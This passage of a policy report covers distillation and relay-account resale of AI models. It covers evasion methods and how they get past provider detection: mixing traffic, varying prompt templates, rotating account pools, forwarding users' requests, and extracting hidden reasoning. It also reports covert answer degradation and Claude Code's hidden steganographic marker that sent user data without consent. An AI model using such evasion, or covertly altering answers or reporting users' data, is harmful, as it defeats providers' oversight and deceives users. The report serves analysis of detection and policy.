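Such a mistake does more harm when a provider closes whole groups of accounts at once. OpenAI bans entire networks of coordinated accounts, amounting to thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 about an OpenAI report from November. Closing the accounts together keeps an operator from moving traffic to the surviving ones, but a customer whose account is wrongly linked to the network can lose it even if it showed no suspicious activity.

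### What other customers' traffic hides

The network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which Anthropic says made detection harder.

Mixing a laboratory's prompts with ordinary requests hides the pattern within an account much better than it hides the pattern across accounts. Suppose a laboratory sends 20,000 variations of one prompt a day through a relay's pool of 500 accounts, or 40 per account. With no other traffic, anyone who opened a single account would see the repetition. If the relay adds 360 ordinary requests to each account every day, the laboratory's prompts fall to a tenth of the account's traffic, and an investigator who reads a sample finds mostly coding and translation. A search across the whole pool would still return 20,000 similar prompts a day.

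The laboratory can make the wider search harder by varying the wording of its prompts. With 1,000 different templates, each would appear only 20 times a day. The provider would then have to group requests by purpose. A search for requests to grade answers against a rubric would also return requests from schools and from software companies that test their own products.

Mixing customers' traffic also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. A shared payment card points to whoever bought the accounts, usually the relay's operator or an account merchant. The laboratory can be traced only through its own requests, so a provider that has linked 20,000 accounts by their payment details has found a relay but must still sort the traffic by customer.

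Moonshot later used a method that would make this sorting even harder. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude, displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Real people wrote those requests for their own purposes, so there was no reason for the same prompt to recur. Alibaba, by contrast, added a fixed instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. A provider that knows such an instruction can search for it directly.

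### Larger campaigns later in 2026

The February report gave no dates for the three campaigns. Later disclosures did, which makes it possible to estimate how busy the accounts were.

Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic wrote to two US senators in June, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including all three from February. DeepSeek had more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, up from an earlier count of 150,000.

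On September 30, OpenAI published its own case, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about attempts to extract protected reasoning, the work a model does before answering, which OpenAI keeps hidden. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from over 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all the operators were a single actor.

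The averages below are approximate, because the companies gave most of their counts as rounded minimums.

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Period | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 1,150 | 26 |
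| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 | 860 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |
| Zhipu, cleaning extracted reasoning | 770,000 | 273 | 10 days | 2,800 | 280 |
| Moonshot, forwarding Kimi users' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
| OpenAI's July case | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | 4 | 2 |

Operators replace accounts as they lose them, so the daily averages understate how heavily an account was used while it was active. If Alibaba had about 3,500 accounts running at any time during the 45 days, each would have lasted about six days and carried around 180 exchanges a day.

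Even so, request volumes vary enormously. A volume limit might have caught Alibaba's accounts on their busiest day, but it would have been useless against Moonshot's forwarding or the campaign at OpenAI. In OpenAI's case, the content of the requests mattered far more. One method was to take encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to decrypt it. Few ordinary users would have any reason to do this, so even four such requests from one user are suspicious.

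Google and OpenAI had also published findings in February. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models but did not explicitly name the actor, according to CNAS. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

### Errors, misses and delays

Anthropic called all 24,000 accounts fraudulent but gave no false-positive rate. It didn't say how many customers appealed or how many accounts it restored. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most. The stricter checks also burden genuine students and founders, and Anthropic didn't say how many of them it delayed or turned away.

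Anthropic did not estimate how much resold traffic it had missed. CNAS points out that the published totals cover only campaigns that companies detected and disclosed, and thinks the real volume is probably far larger.

A provider could roughly estimate the total number of relay accounts by comparing two separate searches. If a search by payment details found 1,000 relay accounts and a search by prompts found 800, with 400 on both lists, the payment search would have caught half of the accounts that the prompt search found. It may then have caught about half of all relay accounts, which would put the total near 2,000. The true number would be higher if some accounts were good at evading both searches. Anthropic's descriptions of the campaigns include no such estimate.

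The figures for Alibaba allow a limited check on what happened after detection. The June letter reported 28.8 million exchanges up to June 5, while the September report gave more than 151 million between May and July. The busiest day had nearly 3 million, so the 36 days from May 1 to June 5 could have had at most about 108 million. At least 43 million exchanges must therefore have come after June 5, which means Alibaba's campaign continued on a very large scale after Anthropic had identified it. The June count may also have missed some earlier traffic.

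Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool, which fits this reading.

The delay before detection is also hard to establish. The February report says only that Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. At OpenAI, the activity began at low volume on July 1, spiked on July 24 and 25, and ended by July 28. OpenAI may have noticed the campaign only because of the spike, or its investigators may already have been watching.

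By October, Anthropic was reporting that it acted much faster. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), the company said it had closed tens of thousands of accounts that it tied to distillation, in many cases less than two hours after a campaign began. It also said that early evidence suggested new safeguards had cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. This is probably a real improvement, but both figures leave out any campaign that Anthropic didn't notice. Sources in the same article said that the Chinese laboratories had turned to OpenAI, which may partly explain a fall at Anthropic.

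IBTimes UK notes that no independent party has published server logs or account records that would confirm the accusations, and Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

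Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it used the February findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China. OpenAI separately traced a campaign to people linked to Moonshot, which gives the conclusion some support. But Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation, so their findings may not be fully independent.

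### Qian's objection

Qian argues that the February report, like the White House memo of April, treats relays as something a few Chinese laboratories designed to extract American models, and so overlooks the wider market. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, agrees and calls the campaigns an offshoot of that market.

Anthropic wrote that the laboratories used commercial services and that one network also carried unrelated requests. But it gave no figure for those requests, so readers can't tell whether distillation made up nearly all of the network's traffic or a small part of it. Because the report counts only the laboratories' exchanges, it makes them look like the main customers.

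Several cases in the September report support Qian. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which would be odd if each company had built a private network. Life-science researchers also reached Claude through relays, mostly for ordinary civilian work.

A Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps used Claude through relays to run thousands of false personas. It generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, nearly six times the 400,000 requests that Anthropic counted for Xiaomi. The studio used many throwaway accounts and gave Claude standing instructions for playing the personas. Heavy, repetitive traffic from coordinated accounts can therefore come from a romance scam as well as an AI lab, and a provider has to read the requests to tell which it is.

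Other evidence supports Anthropic's emphasis on the laboratories. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest the exchanges. That is plausible, but a relay run purely for profit might offer the same selection, since customers in China can buy Chinese models without a relay. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges also show that a single laboratory can be an enormous customer.

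The September report claims more about the sale of logs than the evidence from the relay market shows. Anthropic says that some relays save exchanges to sell to laboratories, and that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, which came from people who had used Claude through intermediaries such as routing services. If that is right, a student's homework question can become a laboratory's training data, and the distinction between a general market for access and a tool for laboratories is less clear than either side suggests.

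Qian seems right about who uses relays, and her reading also explains why bans achieved so little against Alibaba. A customer in a busy market can switch suppliers after a ban, whereas a laboratory that depended on its own network would have to rebuild it. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Attribution may help the provider recognise the same customer in the next pool of fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic did when DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all came back after February. The provider doesn't need it to close a pool, because fraudulent accounts break the rules whoever is using them.

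## The warning signs US agencies tell providers to look for

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory that tells providers how to spot campaigns like the ones Anthropic had found. The agencies focused on distillation, but most of their warning signs describe how accounts behave, so a provider could use them to look for any kind of resale.

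The signs work well for finding accounts with unusually heavy use, but much less well for telling a relay from a customer who uses a lot of AI. A provider that acted on one sign alone could easily punish more legitimate customers than resellers.

### What the agencies allege

The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of how these companies build models.

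The agencies say the companies sent requests to the American models directly through the API, and also through cloud platforms, relays, and aggregators that strip out information about the user. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, software moved the requests to another. StepFun pooled employees' accounts and spread its requests across them, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

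The advisory mostly presents conclusions, though the agencies may well have intelligence that the AI companies lack. It calls the Chinese government "likely" aware of the campaigns, and SecureWorld points out that the advisory offers no direct evidence that the state directed them.

The advisory dates DeepSeek's collection from late 2024 to mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models involved, and those came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need an account to use it. These problems are a reason not to treat the advisory as a precise record, but they don't undermine its general charge, which Anthropic and OpenAI had also made from their own logs.

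The agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for its own programming. This use breaks Anthropic's regional rules but isn't distillation in itself, and in a usage log it would look like any other software company's work.

### Six signs and the honest customers who share them

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the main warning signs. The agencies' summary of immediate actions sets no thresholds, so each provider has to decide how much use is too much.

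**Round-the-clock use** means that an account is automated or serves several people, since one person has to sleep. Honest customers can produce the same pattern. A coding agent, a program that works through a programming task on its own, can run all night, and a company gateway that serves offices in London, Denver and Sydney may never go idle.

Round-the-clock traffic is also a weaker sign of a relay than it first appears. If most of a relay's customers live in China, its traffic should drop in the early hours of the morning there. Traffic with no dip fits automated collection better than it fits use by many students and programmers. For ordinary resale, the timing of the quiet hours may be more informative. An account registered in Canada that goes quiet at 3 a.m. Beijing time every day is worth checking, although its users could also be in Singapore or Perth, which share Beijing's time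 zone.

One warning sign is a subscriber whose monthly token use would cost far more through the API than the subscription fee. Someone who uses $5,000 worth of tokens in a month on a $200 plan might be a reseller splitting the plan among several people, or one programmer who keeps a coding agent busy. Light users subsidise heavy ones on flat-rate plans, and the provider sets the usage limits. A high ratio of usage to price shows that the account is a bad deal for the provider, but it is weak evidence of who is using it.

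One warning sign is a new account that immediately runs at maximum use. A relay's operator has to recover the cost of an account before the provider bans it, so they have a reason to use it fully from the first hour. Most new customers start by trying things out, but exceptions include a programmer who switches from a competitor and connects working software, and a start-up that opens its account on launch day. This is probably the most useful volume-based sign, because it appears early enough for a ban to cost the operator money. It won't reveal a stolen account with a long history.

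One warning sign is enterprise-scale throughput on one subscription, which means that a plan meant for one person processes as much text in a given time as a whole company. The account may be a relay, but it may also belong to a small firm whose staff share a login to save money, or to one programmer running 20 agents at once. Applying this test only to personal subscriptions avoids flagging company gateways and products such as the tutoring service, which normally use API accounts. However, it also misses every relay that pays by the token.

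**Coordinated accounts** are a warning sign that Anthropic relied on when it grouped accounts by payment method and timing. Accounts will also look coordinated when an employer buys 50 subscriptions with one card, or when a class of university students sign up during the same lesson and send the same exercise. A provider can often resolve these cases by contacting the employer or the university. Checking for coordination can also expose accounts with too little traffic for a volume test to flag, such as the ones Moonshot used to forward its users' requests.

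One warning sign is a **sudden change in identifying metadata**, such as the device, software version, language setting or network address. If an account used from a laptop in Toronto for a year suddenly sends requests from a server in Singapore, the owner may have sold it or a thief may have taken it over. The owner may also have moved, started using a VPN or joined a company that routes all its traffic through a gateway. This sign is most useful for detecting stolen accounts, because they pass checks on registration and payment details.

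None of these six signs directly reveals where the end customer is.

The agencies also tell providers to look for thousands or millions of queries on a single topic. This pattern is better evidence of distillation, but checking for it would miss a relay whose customers ask about different topics.

### False alarms among a million accounts

When resold accounts are rare, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms. The figures in this example are invented.

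Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10,000 are resold, and a test for round-the-clock use flags 80% of resold accounts and 2% of honest ones. The test would flag 8,000 resold accounts and 19,800 honest ones, so only about 29% of the 27,800 flagged accounts would be resold.

The provider then adds a second test, for shared payment details, which flags 70% of resold accounts and 5% of honest ones. It acts only on accounts that both tests flag. If the tests are independent, that leaves 5,600 resold accounts and 990 honest ones, so 85% of the flagged accounts are resold. However, the provider now misses 4,400 of the 10,000 resold accounts.

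Two signs are independent if showing one doesn't make an honest account more likely to show the other, and the same is true of resold accounts. Many of the agencies' signs aren't independent because they share a cause. For example, a coding agent that runs all night keeps an account active overnight and also uses far more tokens than its owner's subscription fee would buy through the API.

Suppose the second test looks for overused subscriptions instead of shared payment details. It still flags 5% of all honest accounts, but it flags 60% of those that failed the first test. Both tests then flag 11,880 honest customers, and only 32% of the accounts flagged by both are resold. The provider now misses 2,400 resold accounts that the first test caught, and its flags are barely more accurate.

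| Accounts the provider flags | Resold | Honest | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the first test | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |
| Fail both, tests independent | 5,600 | 990 | 85% |
| Fail both, tests overlap among honest accounts | 5,600 | 11,880 | 32% |
| Fail either, tests independent | 9,400 | 68,310 | 12% |

In the worst case, all 19,800 honest accounts also fail the second test, and the share of correct flags falls to 22%, lower than with the first test alone. A second test raises that share only if, among the accounts already flagged, resold ones are more likely to fail it than honest ones.

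Overlap among resold accounts has the opposite effect. If the busiest resold accounts tend to fail both tests, the provider could keep as many as 7,000 resold accounts instead of 5,600. But the quieter ones would pass both tests, and a third test based on volume probably wouldn't find them either.

A provider should therefore combine signs that have different causes. For example, a coding agent can make a legitimate account busy at 4 a.m. and expensive to serve, but it won't make the account share a payment card with 50 unrelated accounts.

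The results also depend on how common resale is. About 4% of the first test's flags would be right if 1,000 of the million accounts were resold, and about 82% if 100,000 were. A provider can only estimate the share, because it knows only about the resold accounts it has caught. The share probably differs between groups of customers, so a sign that justifies action against newly opened accounts with free credit might not justify it against established businesses.

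The provider could have someone review each flagged account before deciding whether to ban it, but at 15 minutes per account, 27,800 reviews would take 6,950 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work for one person. The agencies also recommend stronger identity verification, which might let some honest customers clear themselves with less work than a manual review.

### Secretly altered answers

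The agencies' most contentious advice is to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers. According to Help Net Security, a provider can limit how deeply the model reasons, have it reach a correct answer by a different route or make its style inconsistent. The provider can also send a suspected operator's requests to a weaker model without saying so.

The secrecy is useful because a banned operator knows immediately that the provider has found the account. Anthropic saw Alibaba move its traffic to another pool after a large ban. An operator who doesn't notice the change may keep paying for poor training data for weeks.

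However, the laboratories are the customers most likely to notice worse answers, because they check the quality of the answers they collect. An ordinary customer doesn't run these checks and may just conclude that the model isn't very good.

The Next Web objects that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know it. In the invented example, a provider that relied on the first test would secretly give worse answers to 19,800 honest customers to reach 8,000 resold accounts. If one of those customers were a small company whose agent checks invoices overnight, the agent might start to miss errors, and the owner could spend days trying to fix software that wasn't broken.

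Secrecy also makes the provider's mistakes harder to discover. When customers lose their accounts, they can appeal, and successful appeals give the provider some idea of how often its test is wrong. Customers who don't know about the change can't appeal, so the provider would have to review a random sample of flagged accounts to get the same information.

Everyone who shares a relay's account gets the altered answers, so if one laboratory shares an account with 40 programmers, the programmers get worse answers too. The programmer in Chengdu would probably blame the relay, which is reasonable because relays often swap models. That might reduce demand for relays, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the relay's operator or the provider had made the substitution.

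The agencies want providers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's answers, which requires knowing who those people are. A doctoral student who opens a new account and sends thousands of similar test questions looks much like a distiller, and could unknowingly publish results under the name of a model that didn't produce the answers. SecureWorld raises the same difficulty for benchmarking and for large business customers, who may now wonder whether a provider has quietly downgraded their service.

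The methods differ greatly in how much harm they do. An honest customer loses almost nothing by getting a different but correct explanation, so a provider could defend using that method on suspicion alone. Charging full price for a weaker model, as dishonest relays do, is hard to justify with a test that is right 29% of the time, and even at 85% the provider would shortchange 990 people. An unsure provider would do better to ask the customer for an explanation or openly lower the account's limits, although either step might alert a real distiller.

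The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which here means adding controlled noise to the model's answers to make its capabilities harder to extract. A provider that did this for every customer wouldn't have to decide which ones to suspect, but Help Net Security notes that stronger protection can make the model less accurate and useful.

### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, because American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as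 a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

The charge of a double standard has some basis. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports, citing OpenAI, that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train models. The ministry's own example is weaker because the Chinese models it mentions are open source and their developers offer them to companies worldwide, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell access on terms that forbid using their models' output this way.

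The ministry also has a reasonable legal argument against calling distillation theft. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a distiller doesn't break into a developer's systems or download the model, and that copyright doesn't cover what distillation takes. But opening accounts under false identities, or paying for them with stolen cards, can be unlawful whether or not distillation itself is lawful. The ministry's statement doesn't address the agencies' specific claims about accounts and relays.

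The spokesperson said that some American AI companies abuse their competitive advantage by putting broad geographic restrictions and other unfair terms in their user agreements. Those geographic restrictions create demand for relays. If this is Beijing's settled view, Beijing is unlikely to help American providers enforce the restrictions, even though its own rules on AI services and its worries about data also give it reasons to oppose relays.

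DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when asked for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

### The White House memorandum and the bill in Congress

The advisory carries out part of a policy the White House announced on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to tell American AI companies which foreign actors were distilling their models and how, to help the companies coordinate, and to develop best practices with them. It also said it would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

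The advisory's names, methods and warning signs partly meet the first and third of these promises. On accountability, KEYT reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American models.

Congress has considered a more formal process in H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. Officials would also have to identify "fraudulent account network providers," a category that could include relay operators and the merchants who supply them. The government would publish a list of attackers, and the Commerce Department would decide whether to add the identified companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The president could also freeze their property.

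These penalties would probably matter more to a company like Alibaba than to the relay market, which has many anonymous and easily replaced operators. Just Security expects that a listing would also significantly burden American cloud platforms and API intermediaries, which would have to screen customers for links to listed laboratories and their affiliates.

The bill hasn't become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 in April. The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), records no later vote. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four other bills, all on chip exports, whose provisions lawmakers were trying to add in November. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027,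 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the unanimous committee vote suggests the change of majority won't be the main obstacle.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a newer bill that two House members introduced on October 22, deals more directly with detection. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting them. The bill sets no deadline for the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

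## The hidden location marker in Claude Code

The agencies' warning signs all come from the provider's side of a relay, so they are little help in locating the end customer. In spring 2026, Anthropic tried to get that information from the customer's side. Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer, and for about three months it checked some users' machines for links to China and sent the result to Anthropic without notifying those users.

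The technical idea was sound, because software on the customer's machine can observe what a relay hides. The secrecy is harder to defend. Anthropic lost a good deal of trust over it and doesn't appear to have published any figures on what it gained.

### What the tool checked

Anthropic added the check in version 2.1.91, released on April 2, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. The release notes didn't mention the check.

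Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but it can send them to another address, such as a company gateway or a relay. The check ran only in the second case. The developer Thereallo (2026) showed in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* that the check recorded whether the computer used a mainland Chinese time zone, whether the address was on a built-in list, and whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI developer or its services. The list had 147 entries, including Chinese cloud and AI companies and resellers of Claude, according to @IT's *Claude Codeの"見えないシステムプロンプト改変"が物議 その目的とは？* (2026).

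The tool sent the answers by making tiny changes to a standard sentence in each request. Security researchers call this steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

Putting the mark in the text made sense because a relay has to pass the text on, so the mark would reach Anthropic together with the account that the relay used. A separate message from Claude Code would have come from the customer's real address, but Anthropic would have had to work out which of the relay's accounts it belonged to.

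For the programmer in Chengdu, Anthropic's log would still show a stranger's account and a server in Singapore. But if she used Claude Code, the text of the request would now also show that her computer was set to China's time zone and that she had sent it to a listed reseller.

### What a mark could prove

A computer's time-zone setting is better evidence of location than the hours when an account is inactive. Shanghai, Singapore and Perth have the same local time, but computers store them as separate settings. 虎嗅网's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026) explains that the setting also stays the same whatever network address the provider sees.

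The marker still reflects a computer's settings rather than facts about the person using it. For example, an engineer who moves from Shanghai to Singapore may leave her laptop on Shanghai time. If her new employer uses a gateway, her requests will carry the marker.

A provider could avoid most of these mistakes by looking at the share of an account's requests that carry the mark. If a gateway in Singapore serves 200 equally active engineers, six of whom have laptops on Shanghai time, about 3% of the account's requests would be marked. On a relay account whose customers are mostly in China, the share might be 90%. Banning every account with a single marked request would cut off all 200 engineers, while a threshold of 50% would spare them and still catch the relay. Anthropic hasn't said whether it used a threshold or whether it banned anyone because of the marks.

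The list of addresses was less precise because it included the internal domains of large Chinese companies as well as resellers, and the tool reported only that an address was on the list, not which address it was. Anthropic could not have determined from this result alone whether a request had come through a commercial relay or a Chinese company's own gateway.

The developers' names may have been the most revealing of the three. Some Chinese developers let customers run Claude Code with Chinese models, and requests sent to those services should never reach Anthropic. If one arrived with a mark showing that the user had addressed it to a Chinese developer, somebody had forwarded it to Claude. Anthropic later accused Moonshot of doing this to users of its Kimi models. The marker could have exposed such forwarding, though Anthropic hasn't said that it did.

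The marker was much less suited to detecting ordinary distillation. A laboratory that collects training data can send its prompts from its own scripts instead of Claude Code, and those requests would carry no mark. Most of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude took place while the check was active or shortly afterwards. The marker therefore didn't prevent a very large campaign, but this doesn't show that it failed, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the traffic came from Claude Code.

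### Discovery and removal

Outside developers found the code at the end of June. The Decoder credits the Reddit user LegitMichel777 with exposing it first. Thereallo, who had been inspecting the tool for privacy reasons, published the relevant code on June 30 and confirmed that the copy carried Anthropic's digital signature. A third analysis, which its author has since deleted from GitHub, described the same mechanism in three recent versions, according to @IT.

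Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X. He called the check "an experiment we launched in March" and said it was meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one for a while, and that the next day's release would remove it.

屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, points out that Anthropic didn't dispute the technical findings and didn't explain why it had kept the check secret. What the tool did on users' computers is therefore well established, but almost nothing is known about what Anthropic did with the marks. Malwarebytes (2026), in *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic*, reported that the company had still not published a detailed account a week after the discovery. Shihipar didn't say how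 many resellers the check had found or how many honest customers it had marked, and no figures seem to have appeared since.

Because of the timing, some Chinese users suspected that the marks were linked to recent account closures. The 虎嗅网 article reported that Anthropic had closed nearly all the accounts of users in China over the previous few days, including one of the writer's two subscriptions. Anthropic may have used the marks to choose those accounts. It could equally have found them through payment details or network addresses, and the check ignored anyone who connected to Anthropic's standard address.

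Anthropic released the code ten weeks before the American order of June 12 that restricted foreigners' access to its models. The order therefore can't have prompted the check, although Malwarebytes suggests it may have.

Shihipar called the marker an "experiment", and a temporary secret check could help a provider measure resale. Three months of marks would give the provider a sample of accounts that probably belong to relays. It could then see how many of them its other tests had missed, and look for shared traits that don't depend on the marker. This would fit Shihipar's statement that stronger measures had made the check unnecessary. However, he didn't say what those measures were, so outsiders can't verify whether they came from the experiment or work any better.

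### The reaction in China

Claude Code had become popular among programmers in China despite Anthropic's restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) describes an internal Alibaba notice that listed the tool as high-risk software and barred staff from using it in the office from July 10. Alibaba owns Shen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.

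Public anger over the marker led Alibaba to ban at least some of the use that Anthropic had been trying to stop. The ban probably had little effect on distillation, which doesn't require employees to have a coding assistant in the office.

On July 8, a vulnerability database run under China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code that could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. Business Standard's *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026) reports that the warning covered versions 2.1.91 through 2.1.196 and advised users to uninstall them or upgrade to a clean release. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude Code to the users this advice was meant for.

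"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer, and nobody has shown that the marker was one. Penligent, a security company, describes the case as a failure of transparency and finds no evidence that the mechanism gave anyone secret control of developers' machines. The complaint about consent is stronger, because the tool sent information about users that they hadn't agreed to send, even if a time zone covering all of mainland China is a very rough location. In the code that Thereallo published, the tool also adds the user's email address, when it has one, to the same block of text, which may be what the database meant by identifiers.

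### Was the secrecy justified?

Developers give Claude Code access to their files and let it run commands because it can't do much useful work otherwise. LegitMichel777 called the hidden reporting "a fundamental violation of user trust" and worried about what else a tool with that much access could do. Thereallo thought Anthropic's aim was reasonable and the feature wasn't malicious, but argued that hiding it makes Anthropic's other privacy statements harder to believe.

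That loss of trust affects many more people than the check did. Most users sent their requests to Anthropic's standard address, so the tool never marked those requests. But users couldn't have known this without reverse-engineering the program, and they have no simple way to rule out a similar check aimed at another group. Malwarebytes now advises developers to review new versions of such tools before installing them in sensitive environments, which will also delay security fixes for companies that follow the advice.

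Both developers also doubted that the check was much use, because a skilled operator could easily defeat it. Thereallo concluded that it mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things", such as running company gateways or research set-ups. This overstates the harm a little, because the tool reported a Chinese time zone or a listed address, and most company gateways in Denver or London would have had neither. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic punished anyone by mistake. But customers it wrongly suspected couldn't have contested the judgement, and neither could customers who receive the covertly altered answers that the US agencies recommend.

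The argument for secrecy is that a detection method works best while its targets don't know about it. This argument is much stronger for checks that run on the provider's own servers than for this one, which Anthropic installed on the computers of the people it wanted to catch. The relay market's specialists in providers' software had a strong reason to look for the marker and may have found it well before June. If they did, it would have kept marking casual users and small resellers while missing the operators who mattered most.

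The source code of Claude Code had also leaked on March 31, two days before the check appeared. In it, alex000kim (2026) found an earlier defence that added fake tools to requests to spoil the data of anyone copying the model. With outsiders already paying attention to its code, Anthropic had little reason to expect another hidden feature to stay hidden for long.

### Open alternatives

Thereallo proposed that Anthropic collect the same information in a documented data field and announce it in the release notes. According to @IT, International Cyber Digest made a similar argument, saying that software companies often collect usage data and that users who know about it can change their settings or block the traffic. But relay operators would read the documentation too, so Anthropic would learn more from the field about honest companies than about resellers. The field could still help honest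 companies explain why their traffic looks unusual.

On November 3, Anthropic listed a new field about custom addresses in its public changelog, along with fields for the customer's plan and seat type. The fields are part of the data that Claude Code produces for OpenTelemetry, an open standard that companies commonly use to monitor their own software. Listing the custom address field publicly is a good example of disclosure, but the field may be more useful to the customer's administrators than to Anthropic's investigators.

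Anthropic could also have disclosed that a check existed while keeping its details private. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes a similar approach to Claude's answers, which carry a watermark that readers can't perceive but that Anthropic announced publicly to comply with European rules on labelling AI-generated text. A sentence in the release notes saying that Claude Code examines custom addresses for signs of resale would have met much of the objection about consent. It would also have prompted operators to look for the check sooner, and Anthropic would have lost some of its three months of data.

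Another approach is attestation, in which the tool proves that a request comes from the genuine program. Typically, the program uses a secret to compute a code for each request, and the provider verifies the code. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want this. According to alex000kim, about ten days before the leak it threatened legal action against OpenCode, a rival coding tool, because outside software was using Claude at subscription rates instead of per-token rates. The leaked source code contained a switch whose name refers to client attestation, although the name alone doesn't show whether the feature was in use.

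Attestation would expose software that pretends to be Claude Code, but by itself it would not detect the programmer in Chengdu if she uses the genuine tool. The code would also have to cover the account she signed in with, so that Anthropic could see when a relay sent her request under a different one. Company gateways also swap accounts, so companies would have to register them with Anthropic to avoid being mistaken for relays. Registration would be a nuisance, but companies would at least know what Anthropic was checking and could correct its mistakes.

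## Identity checks on people: Anthropic's ID rule and the June 2026 export order

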